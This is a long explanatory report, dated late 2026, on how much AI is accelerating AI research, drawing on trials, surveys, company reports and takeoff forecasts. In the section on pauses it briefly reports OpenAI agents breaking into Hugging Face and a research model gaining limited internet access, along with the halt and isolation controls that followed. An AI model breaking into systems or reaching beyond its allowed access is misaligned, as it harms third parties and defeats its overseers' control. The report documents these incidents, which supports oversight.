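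A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. If a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves half an hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two, it saves 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the measured saving is only 5%. Together, the two trials make it likely that AI went from slowing such developers down to speeding them up within about a year, but they can't establish by how much.

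### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. One reason for the difference is that people start doing tasks that AI has made quick. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs because it no longer takes long.

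The value figures may also be too high. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group of people. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who know how badly people misjudge AI's effect on their work, reported the smallest gains of any group.

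Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also over-represent enthusiasts. In a separate review, METR (2026) judged a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Progress in AI also depends on what researchers call "taste", the ability to pick good problems, design useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the parts of taste that come after choosing a problem. The person or model being tested describes each experiment in words. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code for every participant, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results, so a participant's own programming skill makes little difference. Each attempt is limited to 40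 hours of computing and 120 hours overall.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in training data. In an example task they decided not to use, the participant chooses 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The goal is for a small model trained on the selection to predict unseen text as well as possible.

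Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the standard for comparison. An AI model counts as twice as efficient if it reaches the same score with half as much computing. By this measure the best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average AI attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person.

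The efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled about every 3 months (range 1.7 to 5). But the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

These two trends can both hold because progress slows during an attempt. Suppose an expert's score is 95 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that scores about 5% higher throughout reaches 100 after 20 hours, so it counts as twice as efficient. A small improvement in results can therefore look like a large gain in efficiency. That gain is real for a company trying to reach a fixed target with limited hardware, but it doesn't mean that AI's research results are getting twice as good every three months.

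Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having an AI model compare 540 of the final submissions with the published literature. Most followed known recipes or combined known parts, some changed a part, and none included an invention. Another 1,600 or so experiments from the most efficient attempts contained none either. The human experts didn't invent anything either, which weakens the evidence against AI. Of their submissions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a part. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough to produce an invention.

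The models had weaknesses that the experts lacked. The strongest human participants first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Real research also seldom comes with a ready-made score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so that models had to devise their own measure of progress, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. However, the experts had known the scoring method, and with four tasks the drop could be chance.

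When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by 38%, for a 53% increase in total cost. The range runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain, so this is only weak evidence that AI researchers could get around a hardware shortage by thinking for longer. Predicting an experiment's result would save even more computing, because nobody would need to run it. Models have closed about half of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and they will close 90% of it by late 2030 if the slow trend continues.

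TasteVal also adds research taste, which Cunningham and colleagues left out when they estimated that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. On TasteVal, efficiency has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point makes experimental computing about 15% more productive. With this effect included, the loop would sustain itself under most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible if AI directed all the research at a company. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The loop would therefore become self-sustaining only late in the automation of research, if at all.

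### What AI companies record

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

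Anthropic also gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting program is, and Anthropic warns against treating the gain as a speed-up of real training. The models' results can still be usefully compared with each other, since they all started from the same code.

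In another test, Claude agents worked on how a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

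Choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end remain hard for AI. To measure this kind of judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher was about to waste time on a detour and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's step in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of five months earlier. But at 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already good, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

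OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. Until June 2026, the company's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, although the company's computing power had grown too. The agents still needed help with long tasks. Among those they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to step in at least once. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' work. OpenAI thinks its overall progress probably lags behind these figures.

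### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment.

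A few weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview published on November 29 (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. He did not claim that the process ran on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

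Both statements could be true. AI might do a large part of the work without the index rising any faster, if improvements have become harder to find and AI's help only makes up for that. The lab's progress may also have sped up after the October report. But that report used a measured index, and Kavukcuoglu gave no comparable figure, so the remark isn't enough to overturn the finding.

### How much of Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI

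Anthropic is the only company where outside evaluators have tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes of faster progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks there in the autumn of 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated the pace of model improvement had roughly doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

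On those figures, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI's help multiplied that by about 1.7. METR considers the 80% very uncertain and thinks other causes contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. According to the website Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as one of them. METR also found that the gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

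The doubling depends on which models METR counts. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's own index falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny, this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

The exact speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research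 right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The measurement uncertainty is far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so it is reasonable to argue either that Anthropic has crossed the threshold or that it has not.

### From more code to more capable models

Anthropic's figures have different starting points, but the gains get much smaller as the measures get closer to progress in AI.

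| Measure at Anthropic | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program after Claude rewrote it | 52 times | The original program |
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times | 2024 |
| Output, as research staff estimated it | 4 times | Working without AI |
| Pace of improvement in models | About 2 times | March 2024 to October 2025 |

Amdahl's law explains part of the drop between code and output. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a new bottleneck at Anthropic. AI also encourages people to write code they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one kind of error. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them without AI.

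The eightfold figure is still informative. Suppose coding takes half of an engineer's time, and every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, the engineer could finish only twice as many projects and so add only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that the other work has also become faster, each project now contains more code, or engineers have moved to projects that need more of it. METR's Thomas Kwa uses bottleneck models of this kind to estimate how much Anthropic's researchers have gained, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. In the discussion of his argument, one reader says they can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

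More research output doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because of duplicated work and limited computing power. With the median values in Davidson and Houlden's model, four times as much research labour makes software progress about 1.5 times as fast, and eight times as much makes it about 1.9 times as fast. A company could therefore report an eightfold rise in code and a fourfold rise in output while its models improved less than twice as fast.

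The growth models depend on how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and on how much faster AI improves when research effort rises. Code output measures neither, and METR's question about the value of people's work comes closest to measuring the first. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, so a year of better AI raised the value of their work about 1.5 times. That is well short of the tripling that self-sustaining acceleration requires in Cunningham and colleagues' model. Respondents expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, which would be a smaller yearly increase.

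That comparison suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, but too weakly for the acceleration to sustain itself. But the survey covers technical workers in general, and people at AI companies may gain more because they use better AI models earlier. The growth models' predictions also depend on whether the gain keeps growing, since a one-off gain only moves progress to a faster steady rate. Mowshowitz stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This is a fair reason for concern, but the acceleration is only about a year old, and companies may not see a bottleneck until they reach it.

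### How long one round takes

A singularity requires the time between a model and the successor it helped to build to keep getting shorter. Ord asked companies to publish this figure, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports don't include it and instead count code, agents and experiments.

Release dates are poor evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. According to Faisal, Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, 2026, or one every twelve days on average. The versions, called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, and nothing suggests that each one helped to build the next. A car company can launch a new model every year even if each takes five years to develop, because its teams work on several at once.

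TasteVal's three-month doubling measures how quickly one ability improves across models from several companies. Many of those models were in development at the same time, so the doubling time isn't a generation time either. Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether the rounds are getting shorter or each round is bringing a larger gain.

### Pauses and delays

Some of the unevenness in AI progress in 2026 was deliberate. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it put further restrictions on the model Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but that other models took up about 85% of what this freed. The total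 for this kind of work therefore fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1. The pause came after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

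In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, as a precaution, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

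An effect this small is plausible. In the growth equations used for self-improving AI, halting all work would delay the rest of the curve by exactly the length of the halt, without changing its shape. Anthropic's delay stops only one part of the work at one company. Its researchers can keep testing ideas for the next model, its computers can do other work, as OpenAI's did, and its rivals can carry on. When training starts, the company may also have better methods than it would have had six weeks earlier.

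A smaller measure in the same announcement could matter more if the loop gets faster. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait would make a five-month round of improvement about 9% longer, but it would double the length of a two-week round. No round could be shorter than 14 days while the rule was in place.

Such decisions also make it harder to judge from public records how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause could make a chart of released models go flat, then jump when releases resume, even as the company's internal models keep improving.

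## What experts forecast and how the forecasts have fared

In most surveys, experts forecast only when AI will match people. In a few, they also forecast how quickly things would change afterwards, which bears more directly on whether to expect a sudden takeoff or uneven growth.

### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these surveys, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts emailed about 18,500 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. The survey defined human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About 300 people answered each of three questions about what would happen after that level was reached.

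The first question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the respondents, 29% thought the argument was probably right, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it was probably wrong.

For the other two questions, people had to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point. The table gives the median answers from this survey and two earlier ones.

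| After human-level AI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology improves far faster (e.g. tenfold) within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The typical respondent doubts a hard takeoff but expects a dramatic speed-up within a few decades.

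These answers hardly changed in seven years, while the expected date of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the last two surveys. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, and it seems to have changed researchers' minds about when human-level AI will arrive but not about what will happen afterward. Researchers may have settled views on takeoff, or they may have picked round numbers for a question they had rarely considered.

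Wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2047 but at every occupation only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same. When asked for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, people gave one 17 years away, but those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. The questions about takeoff are at least as abstract, so wording could affect their medians just as much.

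The survey also bears on whether automated researchers could make up for a shortage of computers. Respondents estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with half as much of each input. They thought a smaller fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If they are right, many automated researchers working on a fixed stock of computers would achieve less than the simplest growth models imply.

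### Panels of forecasters and economists

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of forecasting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers April and May 2026. Panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey's definition of AGI was a commercial system that beats a highly skilled professional at 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost.

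The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity in its effect on society, a 24% chance that it would rank with farming and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Farming and the rise of humans began two of Hanson's growth modes, so these experts gave about a one-in-three chance of a change on that scale.

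Economic forecasts are much more modest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of 401 members of the public, 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, and 38 forecasters with very good records. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with the usual medium-run forecast of 2.0%.

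In another Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts considered a scenario of rapid AI progress. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that even in that scenario, the median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by 10% or more in 2050. Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires growth of about 19% a year for four years, so most of these experts seem to expect neither a fast nor a slow takeoff, as he defines them, by 2050.

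### The AI Futures Project's model

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster includes an imagined history of the years to 2026, which he wrote in 2021. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls that history garbled but basically reasonable. The blog's author also helped write *AI 2027*.

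The group's current model starts from growth in computing power and research staff. It estimates how much coding work AI can do and how good AI's research taste is, then calculates how fast software improves. It leaves out AI's help with hardware design, which would shorten the takeoff. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was about two. Both are slower than a classic hard takeoff.

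AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast when each category counts equally, or about 75% when each prediction does. At 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario also had one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the actual lead among top American companies was two months at most. That matters because a hard takeoff usually involves one project pulling far ahead.

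In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's work at Anthropic that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have only the best human ones, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

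Their simplest calculation, which needs no further acceleration, has AI reaching the threshold by the end of 2027 if research taste keeps improving at its recent rate. Another simple method gives mid-2028. When they ran the full model and kept only the runs that match today's 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027.

These dates depend heavily on an estimate that METR itself considers very uncertain. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model had been wrong, and keeping only the runs that match the new figure doesn't fix whatever made those runs rare.

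The group's forecasts have also shifted in both directions. FutureSearch, whose forecasters worked on the original scenario, reports that three of the scenario's authors moved their forecasts later during 2025 and that two of them "snapped back" in early 2026.

### Recent forecasts against events

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The table combines some of his results with the AI Futures Project's grading and two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, including *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

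| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems | Experts | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time | Experts | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
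| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | *AI 2027* | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The most striking error is the researchers' forecast about mathematics. More than 1,000 of them answered that survey in December 2024, and they were wrong by almost three decades on a question about their own field. Todd finds that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Advances they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

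Accelerating growth should make forecasts err in one direction, but Todd has a simpler explanation for many of his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Those forecasts would have been too slow even if the new trend had continued without speeding up further. Eighteen months is also a short record. Forecasters overestimated progress in machine translation in the 1950s and driverless cars in the 2010s, and the S-curve forecast by Ge and colleagues was too low for AI in 2026.

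People who expected rapid progress made better near-term forecasts. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median respondent expected human-level AI by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the respondents' combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

### Fast capabilities and slow institutions

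Forecasters did much better on the economy than on AI itself. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. This record fits the view of Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

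A year earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had looked for common ground with the *AI 2027* team. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) predicts that AI will keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029, even as its economic effect comes to rival the internet's. AI's failures on easy questions and ordinary research work in late 2026 are consistent with that prediction.

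The electrification of factories and the slow arrival of driverless cars support this view of how technology spreads. It is less informative about progress inside AI companies, which adopt their own tools within weeks and don't need customers, regulators or new buildings. Slow institutions could hold world output near its trend while AI research accelerated, so correct forecasts about output don't show that the forecasters would have been right about a takeoff.

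### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil has been making predictions with specific dates for longer than almost anyone else in this debate. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains many predictions for 2009 and 2019, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade. They judged roughly half of the 2009 predictions to be right, but more than half of the 105 statements about 2019 to be plainly false.

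Many of the misses concern how people live. For example, Kurzweil expected average lifespans of over a hundred years by 2019. But he was also too early on computing power, where his theory should work best. He predicted that by 2019 about $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. A top gaming graphics card that year cost about that much and performed some 13 trillion standard calculations a second, about 1,500 times fewer, although it was faster at low-precision arithmetic.

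Kurzweil's best-known forecasts, human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, cannot be judged yet. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. In 1999, most researchers thought that date was far too early. It now falls between the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 and the expert panel's forecast of 2050. If he is right about 2029, he will have predicted what AI can do much better than how quickly everything else would change.

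### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the mathematics bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their 2021 debate looking for something to bet on but found little, because their views differ most about a period that hasn't arrived. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by then, and neither model solved it.

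Yudkowsky won, but the result should change an observer's view only a little. He gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so its occurrence doubles the odds in favour of his view. Someone who had thought Christiano twice as likely as Yudkowsky to be right would now consider the two equally likely.

The wider record is also mixed. Yudkowsky expected an abrupt advance from new insight, probably inside one project. Instead, spending has been enormous, several companies have been within months of one another, and systems weaker than superintelligence have reached about $100 billion a year in sales. Christiano was closer on all of that, but he underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. Yudkowsky also expected world output to stay near its trend until very late, and so far it has.

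Christiano now expects much faster change than most forecasters do. In a November interview, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*) quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. Mowshowitz adds that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

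### Whether the four-year test can still be met

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. No such four-year doubling has begun, and there may be little time left for one. If world growth were 3%, 10%, 25% and 50% in successive years, output would slightly more than double (1.03 × 1.10 × 1.25 × 1.50 = 2.1), so the takeoff would still count as slow if output then doubled in one year. If growth were 3%, 3%, 10% and 30%, output would rise by only about half, and a doubling the next year would make the takeoff fast.

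The test requires roughly three years of steeply rising growth first. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and robots and factories followed within a year or two, there would be no time for those three years of growth. That makes a slow takeoff by this test look less likely than when Christiano proposed it in 2018. But if construction, regulation and habit delayed the economic effects for several years, the takeoff would count as slow even though AI had become superhuman almost overnight. The result would depend more on factories and institutions than on how AI had improved.

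### How far apart the forecasters are

Specialists who follow the same evidence disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The AI researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median for full automation is 2040. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 possible but less likely than not, and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. Assuming general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

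Forecasters may agree on dates partly out of habit. According to the expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), first published about a decade earlier, forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when people make them. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents put human-level AI 24 years away, and in 2026 the institute's experts put general intelligence 24 years away.

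Surveys about the shape of growth are even harder to interpret, because respondents may have different shapes in mind. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds researchers divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible. It defines one as AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". But if every round were faster and brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would be faster than exponential. A researcher who expects steady exponential growth and one who expects runaway growth could therefore both say that an explosion is possible.

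METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked directly about acceleration from automated AI research, but only 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters took part. No one has a track record on such questions either. Forecasters can learn within months whether they were right about a test score or a company's revenue, but they can't check their answers to AI Impacts' two-year questions until two years after human-level AI exists. The median answers to those questions have stayed at 20% and 10% since 2016.
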